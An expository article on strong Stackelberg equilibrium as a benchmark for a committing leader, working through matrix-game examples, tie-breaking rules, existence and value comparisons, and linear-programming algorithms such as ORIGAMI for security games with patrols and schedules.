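# Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium as the Leader's Benchmark in Security Games and Extensive-Form Games

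## Committing first against an opponent who best-responds

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and chooses its own best response. A firm that builds a large factory before its rival decides how much to produce is a leader, and so is a police force whose patrols an intruder can watch for weeks. The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's best commitment when a follower who is indifferent between several responses picks the one the leader prefers. Researchers in game theory and computer science use the leader's payoff in this equilibrium as a benchmark for the leader's other strategies.

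### One small game

Game theorists write a two-player game with finitely many actions as a payoff matrix. One player chooses a row, the other a column, and the cell where they meet gives each player's payoff, a number that measures how much that player values the outcome. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) explains commitment with a two-by-two game often used as the example in this field. The leader chooses row a or b, the follower chooses column c or d, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

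| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The follower earns 1 by answering a with c or b with d, and nothing otherwise. The leader gains 1 by playing a instead of b, whatever the follower does, and gains 2 when the follower plays d instead of c, whatever the leader does. The leader would therefore like to play a and have the follower play d, but a follower who expects a does better by playing c.

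A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as a with probability 0.49 and b with probability 0.51. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. Players compare strategies by expected payoff, which is the sum of the payoffs in all cells, each weighted by the probability of reaching that cell. A best response to the other player's strategy is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. If several actions tie for the highest expected payoff, every mixture of them is also a best response.

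Suppose that the players choose simultaneously. The standard prediction is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Row a gives the leader 1 more than row b against c (1 rather than 0) and against d (3 rather than 2), and therefore against any mixture of the two columns. Row a thus strictly dominates b, so a leader who best-responds never puts any probability on b. The follower can infer this and chooses c, which gives the follower 1 against a, while d gives 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (a, c), where each player earns 1.

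The cell (b, d) would give the leader 2 and the follower the same 1. It is not an equilibrium when the players move simultaneously, because a leader who expected d would switch to a and get 3, and a follower who foresaw the switch would go back to c.

### Committing to a row, then to probabilities

Now suppose the leader first commits to b. The follower sees this and plays d, which gives 1, rather than c, which gives 0. The leader earns 2, twice the Nash payoff, by committing to a row that is worse than the other whatever the follower plays. Dickerson (2021) points out in the lecture course *Applied Mechanism Design for Social Good* that the sum of the payoffs also rises, from 2 to 3.

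The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability that the leader plays a. The follower's payoff from c is 1 against a and 0 against b, so its expected payoff is p from c and, similarly, 1 − p from d. The follower's strict best response is therefore d when p is below one half and c when p is above it. The leader's expected payoff is 2 + p if the follower plays d, but only p if the follower plays c.

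| Probability of a | Follower expects from c | Follower expects from d | Best response | Leader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | d | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | d | 2.49 |
| 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.501 | d | 2.499 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | c and d tie | 2.5 if d, 0.5 if c |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | c | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | c | 1 |

At p = 0.49 the follower prefers d, which yields 0.51, to c, which yields 0.49, so the leader expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Raising p further helps the leader as long as the follower still chooses d. Under d the two expected payoffs always add up to 3, so the follower loses what the leader gains. Committing to b alone leaves the follower with 1, the same as in the Nash outcome, but at p = 0.49 the follower gets only 0.51 and would have been better off if the leader could not commit.

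When p is exactly one half, the follower is indifferent between c and d. If the follower plays d, the leader earns 2.5, the most that any commitment can bring in this game. If the follower plays c, the leader earns 0.5, which is less than the Nash payoff. A follower who mixes the two gives the leader something in between. Because the leader's payoff at this one value of p can vary by 2 points, any definition of the leader's best commitment has to say how the follower breaks ties. If the follower played c at the tie, the leader would have no best commitment, because p = 0.49 earns less than p = 0.499, which earns less than p = 0.4999, and so on, with the payoff approaching 2.5 but never reaching it. A leader can stop slightly short of one half and lose almost nothing, but overshooting by the same amount loses nearly 2 points.

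### Why commitment helps

The leader commits to playing b about half the time, which lowers its payoff by 1 each time it does so. The commitment makes the follower switch from c to d, which raises the leader's payoff by 2 every time. At p = 0.49, the leader loses 0.51 on average from playing b and gains 2 from the follower's switch, so its expected payoff is 1.49 higher than in the Nash outcome.

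A player in a simultaneous game cannot make this trade. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed, and with the follower's column fixed, playing a with lower probability only reduces the player's payoff. A leader who commits also determines the follower's column, because the follower best-responds to the commitment.

How much the leader can gain depends on what the follower wants. A cautious player who knew nothing about the opponent's payoffs might look for the maximin strategy, the mixed strategy whose worst-case expected payoff is highest. In the two-by-two game the worst case is always c, which gives the leader an expected payoff of p, so the maximin strategy is to play a for certain, with a guaranteed payoff of 1. In both the maximin and Stackelberg settings the opponent responds to the leader's strategy, but the maximin opponent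 tries to minimize the leader's payoff, whereas a Stackelberg follower maximizes its own and so plays d for any p below one half.

If the game were zero-sum, with the follower's payoffs the exact negatives of the leader's, the two kinds of opponent would be the same and the gain would vanish. The follower would always answer with c, because c gives the leader 2 points less than d, and the leader's best commitment would be a, worth 1. The general result is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It states that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest payoff the first player can guarantee with a mixed strategy equals the lowest ceiling the second player can impose on it. It follows, as Conitzer explains, that the optimal mixed strategies to commit to in these games are exactly the maximin strategies, and that committing to one neither helps nor hurts.

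Rock-paper-scissors shows why the theorem needs mixed strategies. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who commits to rock where the opponent can see it loses every time. A player who commits to playing each action with probability one third expects 0, the same as in the simultaneous game, because knowing those probabilities doesn't help the opponent.

### What commitment requires

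The leader's advantage depends on being unable to change the commitment. If the leader announced b but could still switch, a would give it 1 more whichever column the follower picked. Conitzer notes that the follower would anticipate the switch and play c anyway. The same problem arises with a mixed commitment. Once the follower has answered the 0.49 mixture with d, the leader would get 3 rather than 2.49 by playing a for certain.

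The follower must also see the commitment. If the leader commits to b in secret, the follower still expects a and plays c, and the leader gets 0, the worst payoff in the table.

Randomizing helps this leader only if the follower chooses a column before learning which row was drawn. When the leader commits to the 0.49 mixture, the follower knows the two probabilities but not the draw. If the leader instead tossed the coin first and then committed to the resulting row, the follower would see that row and answer a with c and b with d. The leader would earn 1 or 2, for an average of 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.51. No such lottery can average more than 2, the payoff from the better row.

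We can describe commitment as an ordinary game in which the players take turns and the leader's first move is to choose a mixed strategy. Conitzer agrees that this is correct but finds it awkward, because the leader then has infinitely many first moves, one for every value of p, and a computer cannot store the resulting game tree. Working directly from the four cells of the matrix avoids this problem.

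The two players also need different knowledge. To compute the best commitment, the leader must know the follower's payoffs, which in the example determine where the switch from d to c occurs. The follower needs to know only its own payoffs and the probabilities it faces, except when breaking ties. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, contrast this with the simultaneous game, where a follower who cannot see the leader's strategy has to deduce it from the leader's payoffs. They think it is much harder in practice to justify assuming that the follower can do this than assuming that it observes the strategy. But attackers may decide that watching the defences is not worthwhile, especially where the defenders are undercover officers, and Korzhyk and colleagues suggest that a simultaneous game may then describe the situation better.

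### From duopoly to patrols

The model began in economics. Heinrich von Stackelberg, in *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934; English translation 2011), studied markets with only two sellers, building on Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 analysis. Suppose the price of a good equals 12 minus the total quantity on sale, and production costs nothing. If both firms choose their quantities simultaneously, as in Cournot's model, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm instead commits to a quantity first, its rival's best response is to produce half the difference between 12 and that quantity. When the leader produces 6, the follower produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the firms earn 18 and 9. As in the two-by-two game, the leader would like to revise its choice afterwards, since its best response to a rival producing 3 is 4.5, but it profits from being unable to do so.

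Von Stackelberg did not expect such a market to settle down. According to Wako and Ohta's *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, he thought the follower would eventually try to lead, because the leader earns more. If both firms produce the leader's 6 units, the price in the example drops to zero and neither earns anything. The theory of commitment takes the roles as given.

The leader in the duopoly commits to a definite quantity. Commitment to probabilities entered the study of non-zero-sum games through inspection problems, where one party has promised to do something and the other can check only now and then. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspected party cannot do the same, because it cannot openly threaten to break its promise. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010),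 in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, later gave a complete analysis of commitment to mixed strategies in finite two-player games.

Patrols and inspections fit the model because guards are too few to be everywhere and must randomise, and their routine lasts long enough for an opponent to learn how often they visit each place. Police at Los Angeles International Airport, who used a program based on a Stackelberg game to plan road checkpoints and dog patrols, were leaders, and anyone who watched them before choosing where to attack was a follower.

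## The definition of strong Stackelberg equilibrium and why its value is the benchmark

The definition of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium must specify how the follower breaks ties. In the two-by-two game, for example, the follower is indifferent at p = 0.5, and the leader earns either 2.5 or 0.5 depending on the follower's choice.

Take a game G in which each player has finitely many actions. Write x for a commitment of the leader and j for an action of the follower, and let u_L(x, j) and u_F(x, j) be the expected payoffs of the leader and the follower when they play x and j. Action j is a best response to x if u_F(x, j) ≥ u_F(x, k) for every follower action k. The set of all best responses to x is BR(x). A strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) is a commitment x and an action j that solve the following problem:

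maximise u_L(x, j) over all commitments x and all actions j in BR(x).

The maximum is the SSE value, V(G). The leader maximizes over both x and j, but j must be a best response to x. Letting the leader choose j from BR(x) is the same as assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Mixed responses can't raise the maximum, because a mixture of best responses gives the leader an average of her payoffs from those responses, which can't exceed the largest of them.

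Korzhyk and colleagues write the definition with a response function g, which assigns a follower response to every commitment the leader might make. This makes explicit that the leader must predict the follower's response even to commitments it does not make, so that it can compare them with the one it does. In the two-by-two game, g(p) is d when p ≤ 1/2 and c when p > 1/2.

### Followers who break ties against the leader

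The weak Stackelberg equilibrium (WSE) instead assumes that the follower picks whichever of its best responses is worst for the leader. The leader's payoff from a commitment x is then the minimum of u_L(x, j) over the actions j in BR(x), and a WSE is a commitment that maximises this minimum.

Such a commitment may not exist. The two-by-two game has none, because the leader's payoff rises towards 2.5 as p approaches one half but drops to 0.5 when p equals one half.

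Kroer (2022, *Lecture Note 16*) finds the same problem in an inspection game. The leader is an inspector who wants to deter cheating, and each cell lists the inspector's payoff first.

| | cheat | no cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **inspect** | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| **no inspection** | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector inspects with probability q, the follower gets −9q + (1 − q) = 1 − 10q from cheating and 0 from honesty. The two payoffs are equal at q = 1/10. In the SSE the inspector chooses this q, the follower stays honest, and the inspector's expected payoff is −0.1. Under the weak rule the follower cheats at q = 1/10, and the inspector gets −9.6. To keep the follower honest, the inspector would have to choose q slightly above 1/10, but a q closer to 1/10 would always give a higher payoff, so no q is optimal.

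The leader's pessimistic value is the supremum, over all commitments, of what the leader earns when the follower breaks ties against the leader. It exists even in games with no WSE. The SSE value is the leader's optimistic value. The two values are equal in both the two-by-two game (2.5) and the inspection game (−0.1). *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls the optimistic value the Highest Leader Payoff and the pessimistic value the Lowest Leader Payoff.

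Von Stackelberg's duopoly model needs no tie rule, because the follower has exactly one best quantity for each quantity the leader might produce. Leitmann (1978), in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies*, extended the concept to followers with several equally good responses. His leader minimises a cost, and a generalized Stackelberg strategy guarantees an upper bound on that cost whichever rational response the follower picks. This is the pessimistic rule, which Başar, Bensoussan and Sethi (2010), in *Differential games with mixed leadership*, call the "generalized Stackelberg solution". Alj, Breton and Haurie (1988), in *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games*, applied the leader-follower model to dynamic games, which are played in stages. Papers on security games usually trace both the "strong" and "weak" rules to Leitmann and their names to the 1988 paper, although Leitmann's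 guarantee corresponds only to the weak rule.

### Existence, and one value for many equilibria

An SSE always exists in a finite game. For each follower action j, let the best-response region X(j) be the set of commitments to which j is a best response. A commitment x is a list of nonnegative probabilities that add up to 1, and it belongs to X(j) if u_F(x, j) ≥ u_F(x, k) for every other action k. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality, and X(j) is a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. It is also closed, meaning it contains its own boundary, because the inequalities allow equality.

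The follower has finitely many actions, so every commitment has at least one best response and lies in at least one region. On each nonempty region, the leader's payoff u_L(x, j) is linear over a closed and bounded polytope, so it reaches a maximum at a corner. The largest of these maxima is V(G), and the commitment and action that produce it are an SSE. Kroer derives existence from the same decomposition, using an algorithm that solves one linear program for each region.

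In the two-by-two game, X(d) contains every p from 0 to 0.5 and X(c) every p from 0.5 to 1. The leader's best payoff is 2.5 on X(d), at the corner p = 0.5, and 1 on X(c), at the corner p = 1, so V(G) = 2.5. The point p = 0.5 belongs to both regions. The weak rule gives the leader the lower of the two payoffs there, so the leader no longer gets 2.5 at the only point in X(d) that yields it.

A game has only one SSE value, since V(G) is the largest number in a set, but it may have several SSEs. Suppose the leader's payoff from (a, c) were 2.5 instead of 1. The leader would then earn 2.5 by committing to a, with the follower responding with c, and would still earn 2.5 from the even mixture, with the follower responding with d. The leader would be indifferent between the two commitments, but the follower would get 1 when the leader commits to a and only 0.5 when the leader mixes.

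This uniqueness is one reason to measure a leader's performance against V(G). A game can have several Nash equilibria that give the same player different payoffs, so using "the Nash payoff" as a benchmark requires first choosing among them. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, discuss each player's commitment value as a possible solution concept. The value depends on who leads. If the column player led in the two-by-two game, the row player would still answer every commitment with the dominant row a, and the column player could get no more than 1.

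### Comparisons with other payoffs

V(G) is the benchmark mainly because no commitment can earn the leader more against a best-responding follower. If the leader commits to x and the follower best-responds, breaking ties however it likes, the leader earns u_L(x, j) for some j in BR(x), or an average of such payoffs if the follower mixes. The maximisation that defines V(G) includes every such pair (x, j), so none of them pays the leader more than V(G). The difference between V(G) and what a commitment earns from a best-responding follower is therefore never negative, and researchers can read it as a loss. The leader also can't beat V(G) by drawing a commitment at random and showing it to the follower, since each possible commitment earns at most V(G).

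The leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at most V(G), because the follower best-responds to the leader's equilibrium strategy, so the leader could get the same payoff by committing to that strategy. This argument requires that the leader can commit to mixed strategies, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, also prove that the leader's payoff in any correlated equilibrium is at most V(G). In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a cell of the payoff matrix from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player which action to play, and neither player gains by disobeying. When the mediator tells the follower to play j, the follower can infer a distribution x_j over the leader's rows, and it obeys only if j is a best response to x_j. The leader's expected payoff in these draws is u_L(x_j,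 j), which is therefore at most V(G), and its overall payoff is an average of such terms. The argument relies only on the follower's obedience, so the bound would hold even if the mediator could force the leader to comply.

V(G) is also at least the maximin value, the most the leader can guarantee whatever the follower does. A leader who commits to a maximin strategy earns at least this value against every follower action, including every best response. The pessimistic value is also at least the maximin value, because the bound holds even for the best response that is worst for the leader.

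The gap between these values depends on the game. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a security game with three targets and one guard, in which the attacker gets 1 for hitting an unguarded target and 0 for hitting a guarded one. The defender gets 0 if the attacked target is unguarded, and 1, 2 or 3 if the attack hits target one, two or three while it is guarded. The defender's maximin strategy guards the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which gives it an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever target is attacked. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender guards each target with probability 1/3, the attacker hits them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the defender again expects 6/11. In the SSE, the defender also commits to guarding each target with probability 1/3, but the attacker breaks the three-way tie by attacking target three, so the defender expects 3 × 1/3 = 1.

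| Game | Leader's maximin value | Leader's Nash payoff | SSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two game | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Inspection game | −6 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Three targets, one guard | 6/11 | 6/11 | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the inspection game, the maximin strategy is to inspect every time, which limits the damage to 6 if the follower is certain to cheat. In the Nash equilibrium the inspector inspects with probability 1/10, as in the SSE, but the follower cheats one time in five. The inspector and the guard each act the same way in both equilibria, so they gain from commitment only because the follower breaks the tie in their favour.

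Rock-paper-scissors has the same entry in every column because it is zero-sum, and in such games the maximin value, the Nash payoff and V(G) are equal by the minimax theorem. Ties don't affect the leader either, because all best responses to x give the follower the same payoff and therefore give the leader the same payoff, so the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal. The 1988 paper on sequential Stackelberg equilibria contains a dynamic counterpart, in which the equilibrium of a zero-sum game corresponds to a sequential maximin equilibrium.

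### Why the tie rule is less generous than it looks

The standard defence of the favourable tie rule is that the leader can often turn the response it wants into the follower's only best response by shifting its commitment slightly. This matters in security because a police force has no reason to hope that an intruder who finds two terminals equally attractive will choose the better guarded one. In the two-by-two game, the leader commits to a probability just below one half. In the game with three targets, the defender lowers the probability of guarding target three by 0.002 and raises the probabilities for the other two by 0.001 each. The attacker then strictly prefers target three, and the defender's expected payoff is 3 × (1/3 − 0.002) = 0.994.

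Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, credit Kiekintveld and co-authors with first making this argument explicitly for security games, in 2009. They also report that security-game researchers chose the SSE mainly because a WSE may not exist.

In general, the argument requires the leader's desired response to be inducible, meaning that some commitment makes it the follower's unique best response. Let (x*, j*) be an SSE and let x′ be a commitment to which j* is the only best response. Suppose the leader plays x* with probability 1 − ε and x′ with probability ε. Against x*, j* is at least as good for the follower as any other action, and against x′ it is strictly better, so it is the unique best response to the mixture for every positive ε. The leader earns (1 − ε)V(G) + ε u_L(x′, j*), which approaches V(G) as ε goes to 0. The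 pessimistic value therefore equals the optimistic one.

The two-by-two game also provides a different argument for the rule. If the follower played c at the tie with any positive probability, the leader would earn less than 2.5 there and would again have no best commitment. An optimal commitment therefore exists only if the follower is certain to play d at the tie. In this game, the favourable rule follows from requiring an equilibrium between a leader who optimises and a follower who best-responds.

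Von Stengel and Zamir turned the first argument into a theorem. They proved that the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal in generic games, which are games whose payoffs have no special coincidences. Bulinski and colleagues make this precise by noting that the values are equal for all payoffs outside a set of measure zero. If the payoffs were drawn from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the values would be equal with probability one.

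Whether the leader can induce action j depends on the largest margin by which the leader can make j better for the follower than all other actions. If the margin is positive, j is inducible. If it is negative, j is never a best response, so the follower never plays it in the SSE. Only a margin of exactly zero can produce an exception, because j is then a best response to some commitment but always ties with another action. Adding a constant to all of the follower's payoffs from j raises the margin by that constant. Whatever the other numbers in the matrix, only one value of the constant makes the margin zero, and a random draw has probability zero of picking that value, which is why exceptions are so rare.

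Suppose the two-by-two game has a third follower action, e, that always gives the follower 0.5 and the leader 4. When p is one half, all three actions give the follower 0.5. For any other p, either c or d gives more, so the region X(e) is a single point. The optimistic value is 4, but the pessimistic value is still 2.5, and the leader can't get 4 by shifting p slightly because the follower would then prefer c or d. If e gave the follower 0.51, the leader could get 4 without relying on a tie, by choosing a p between 0.49 and 0.51. If e gave the follower 0.49, the follower would never choose it and both values would be 2.5.

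To compare commitment with Nash equilibrium, von Stengel and Zamir consider every equilibrium of the commitment game, whatever the follower does at ties. They prove that the leader's payoffs in these equilibria form an interval from the pessimistic value to the optimistic value, which shrinks to a point in generic games. In the extended game, the interval runs from 2.5 to 4. The simultaneous version of that game has two Nash equilibria. One is (a, c), which gives the leader 1. In the other, the leader mixes evenly and the follower plays e, which gives the leader 4 whichever row it plays, so the leader has no reason to deviate. The pessimistic value of 2.5 is thus lower than one of the Nash payoffs. This is consistent with their theorem, which states that the lowest commitment payoff is at least the lowest Nash payoff and the highest is at least the highest. Only V(G) is at least as large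 as every Nash payoff in every game. Von Stengel and Zamir add in their 2010 paper that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

### A ceiling under assumptions

The equality of the two values concerns what the leader can get close to earning, but the SSE commitment itself is still risky. If the follower breaks the tie against the leader, the even mixture in the two-by-two game earns 0.5, inspecting one time in ten earns −9.6, and guarding three targets equally earns 1/3. These are below the maximin values of 1, −6 and 6/11, so a leader who plays the exact SSE commitment can do worse than one who ignores the follower's payoffs.

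Bulinski and colleagues prove that mixed commitments normally have this exposure. They call an SSE unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that pays the leader strictly less. When both players' payoffs come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The leader's maximum is at a corner of a best-response region X(j), and each corner is either a pure strategy or a point where j ties with another follower action. The tied action can't pay the leader more, because the leader already has the maximum, and with random payoffs it almost never pays the same amount, so it almost always pays less.

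The difference is usually not tiny either. Bulinski and colleagues fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's uniformly between −W and W. For large W, the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and that the unfavourable response lowers the leader's payoff by at most Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W.

Imprecision in the commitment matters for the same reason. As Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) explain in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, slightly rounding the probabilities in a Nash equilibrium changes little, because we check for gains from deviation with the other player's strategy held fixed. But the follower in a Stackelberg game responds to the rounded commitment, and if it was indifferent before, the leader's payoff can change abruptly.

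Shifting slightly away from the tie protects the leader only against a follower who finds its best response exactly. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) studies followers who may choose any action whose payoff is within δ of the best, including the one worst for the leader. In one of its games, both the SSE strategy and the maximin strategy earn at least 1/4 less than the leader could get against such a follower. Guo and colleagues point out that in security games, constraints on patrols can also rule out this shift, even when the attacker is perfectly rational.

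V(G) is an upper bound on the leader's payoff only when the follower observes the commitment and best-responds to it. In the two-by-two game, a follower who mistakenly played d in response to a would give the leader 3, which is 0.5 more than the SSE value. Without any assumptions about the follower, the leader can guarantee only the maximin value, which is 1 in that game.

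## Computing the value in matrix games and security games

The SSE value is defined by comparing infinitely many commitments. In *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm reduced this comparison to one linear program for each follower action. A linear program maximises a linear function of several variables subject to linear inequalities, and standard software can solve programs with many thousands of variables.

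### One linear program per follower action

The method starts by guessing the follower's response. Take a follower action j and look for the commitment that earns the leader most when the follower plays j, considering only commitments to which j is a best response. If the leader plays each of its actions i with probability x_i, the program is:

maximise Σ_i x_i u_L(i, j)

subject to Σ_i x_i u_F(i, j) ≥ Σ_i x_i u_F(i, k) for every follower action k,

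Σ_i x_i = 1, and x_i ≥ 0 for every i.

These constraints describe the best-response region X(j), so the program finds a corner of that region that gives the leader the highest payoff. If no commitment satisfies the constraints, j is never a best response and the leader can discard it. The leader solves the program for every follower action and keeps the solution with the highest payoff, which is V(G).

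In the two-by-two game, the program for d maximises 3x_a + 2x_b subject to x_b ≥ x_a and has a maximum of 2.5, at x_a = x_b = 1/2. The program for c maximises x_a subject to x_a ≥ x_b and has a maximum of 1, so the leader uses the solution for d.

If the follower also has the third action e, which is a best response only to the even mixture, the leader solves a third program, which returns 4. The inequalities allow equality, so the method assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader cannot tell from the value alone that it depends on a tie.

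The method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff matrix. Nash equilibria are harder to compute. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, point out that finding even one is PPAD-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PPAD-complete problem. Finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

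### Security games

In a security game, the attacker chooses one of n targets, and the defender has m resources, such as dog teams or air marshals, to cover them. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if it is attacked while covered and one for each if it is attacked while uncovered. Covering the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but adding a second resource there or covering other targets does not change the payoffs.

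The multiple-program method works here in principle, with one program for each target, but the number of variables is a problem because each of the defender's pure strategies is a complete allocation of resources to targets. The dog patrols at Los Angeles airport had roughly 800 possible allocations. With 100 targets and 10 resources there are 1.7 × 10¹³, according to Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*. They avoid listing allocations by describing a commitment through its coverage probabilities, where c_t is the probability that a resource covers target t. A player's expected payoff from an attack on t is then c_t times the covered payoff plus (1 − c_t) times the uncovered payoff. The defender's commitment is now just n numbers, one for each target, and each program chooses them subject to 0 ≤ c_t ≤ 1 and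 a total of at most m, the number of resources.

The defender still has to turn the n coverage probabilities into a lottery over allocations. If any resource can go to any target, such a lottery always exists. Two guards can cover each of three targets with probability 2/3 by picking at random which target to leave empty. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr extend this to resources that can each reach only some of the targets. They put the probabilities in a table with a row for each resource and a column for each target, where every row and column adds up to at most 1. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any such table is a weighted average of tables that contain only zeros and ones, each of which is an allocation. An algorithm finds these allocations and their weights in polynomial time.

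The attack set contains the attacker's best responses to the defender's coverage, which are the targets that give the attacker its highest expected payoff. In an SSE, the attacker chooses the target in this set that is best for the defender.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets, A and B, and all payoffs are 0 if the attacker hits the target where the guard is.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if uncovered | Defender's payoff if uncovered |
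|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | −5 |
| **B** | 3 | −1 |

If the guard covers A with probability c and B with probability 1 − c, the attacker expects 5(1 − c) from A and 3c from B. The two are equal at c = 5/8.

| Coverage of A | Attacker expects from A | Attacker expects from B | Attack set | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | A | −2.5 |
| 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.86 | A | −1.9 |
| 0.625 | 1.875 | 1.875 | A and B | −0.625 if B, −1.875 if A |
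| 0.63 | 1.85 | 1.89 | B | −0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | B | −1 |

The program for A requires c ≤ 5/8, and its best solution is c = 5/8, where the defender gets −5 × 3/8 = −1.875. The program for B requires c ≥ 5/8. A smaller c is better for the defender here because the guard is at B more often, so the best solution is again c = 5/8, where the defender gets −1 × 5/8 = −0.625. The SSE value is therefore −0.625, with coverage 5/8 for A and 3/8 for B. If the attacker broke the tie by hitting A instead, the defender would lose 1.875, three times as much. Covering A with probability 0.63 removes that risk and lowers the defender's payoff by 0.005.

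### Why the best coverage leaves the attacker tied

Suppose the guard covers A with probability 0.7. The attacker expects 1.5 from A and 2.1 from B, so it attacks B. The guard is covering A more than is needed to deter an attack there. Each percentage point of coverage moved from A to B raises the defender's payoff by 0.01 until A becomes as attractive as B. Past that point, the attacker switches to A and the defender's payoff drops.

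The same reasoning applies to any number of targets. Coverage at a target outside the attack set helps the defender only by deterring attacks there, so the defender can move any excess to the attacked target until the other covered targets tie with it, unless the attacked target already has full coverage or no coverage is left to move. An optimal defender therefore deliberately makes the attacker indifferent, and security games with many covered targets have many-way ties.

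Kiekintveld and colleagues built a fast algorithm, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), on this fact. If an uncovered target t pays the attacker u_t and a covered one pays v_t, then holding the attacker's expected payoff at t down to x takes coverage of

(u_t − x) / (u_t − v_t).

ORIGAMI sorts the targets by u_t and lowers x to each target's uncovered payoff in turn, adding coverage to all the targets above that level so that they stay tied. It stops when the next step would need more resources than the defender has, and then divides the remaining resources among the tied targets so that they stay tied. It also stops if a target reaches full coverage, because the defender can't reduce the attacker's payoff there any further.

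With one guard and two targets, x starts at 5. Lowering it to B's uncovered payoff of 3 requires coverage of 2/5 at A and leaves 3/5 of the guard's time. Each further reduction of 1 requires another 1/5 at A and 1/3 at B, or 8/15 in total, so the remaining 3/5 lowers x by 9/8 to 1.875. Coverage is then 2/5 + 9/40 = 5/8 at A and 3/8 at B. If a third target paid the attacker 1 when uncovered, lowering x to 1 would require 4/5 at A and 2/3 at B. That total of 22/15 is more than one guard can provide, so the third target would get no coverage.

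ORIGAMI chooses the coverage that makes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. It uses the defender's payoffs only at the end, to pick the tied target that is best for the defender and so obtain V(G). This coverage is still optimal for the defender. To get a higher payoff from an attack on B, the defender would have to cover B more, and since the guard has no spare time, A would lose coverage and the attacker would go there instead. This reasoning holds when coverage strictly helps the defender and strictly hurts the attacker at every target.

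In experiments with randomly drawn payoffs, DOBSS, an older algorithm that lists every allocation, took an average of 4.68 minutes for 20 targets and five resources, and ran out of memory on larger games. ERASER, a program by Kiekintveld and colleagues that uses coverage probabilities but doesn't require the payoff restrictions, took 13.3 minutes for 3,000 targets and 25 resources. ORIGAMI solved games of that size in seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 resources, it took 1.51 hours on a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory.

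### Schedules and resources of different kinds

One resource can often cover several targets together, and such a set of targets is called a schedule. For example, an air marshal who flies out also has to fly back, and covers both flights. Cooke (2022), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, works through a game in which a single guard can protect either target 1 or targets 2 and 3 together. Both players get 0 if the attacked target is covered. If it is uncovered, the attacker gets 4, 3 or 2 and the defender gets −2, −1 or −5 for targets 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Target 3 always has the same coverage as target 2 and gives the attacker less, so no attacker chooses it. The attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2 when the guard protects target 1 with probability 4/7. The defender then expects −4/7 if the attacker breaks the tie by attacking target 2.

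When resources are assigned to schedules, coverage probabilities may not correspond to any lottery over assignments. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give an example with four targets and two resources. One resource can cover targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the other can cover 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If each resource chooses either of its pairs half the time, the probabilities for every target add up to 1. But whichever pairs the resources choose, the pairs overlap in one target, so the defender covers only three. Suppose the defender gets 1 if the attacked target is covered and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the reverse. A program that merely adds the probabilities returns a benchmark of 1, which no commitment can reach, while the true V(G) is 3/4.

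Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists depends on the size of the schedules and on whether all resources can cover the same schedules. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr settled the main cases, assuming that a resource may always cover only some of the targets in its schedule.

| Schedules | Identical resources | Different resources |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Pairs that join two separate groups of targets | Polynomial | NP-hard |
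| Any pairs | Polynomial | NP-hard |
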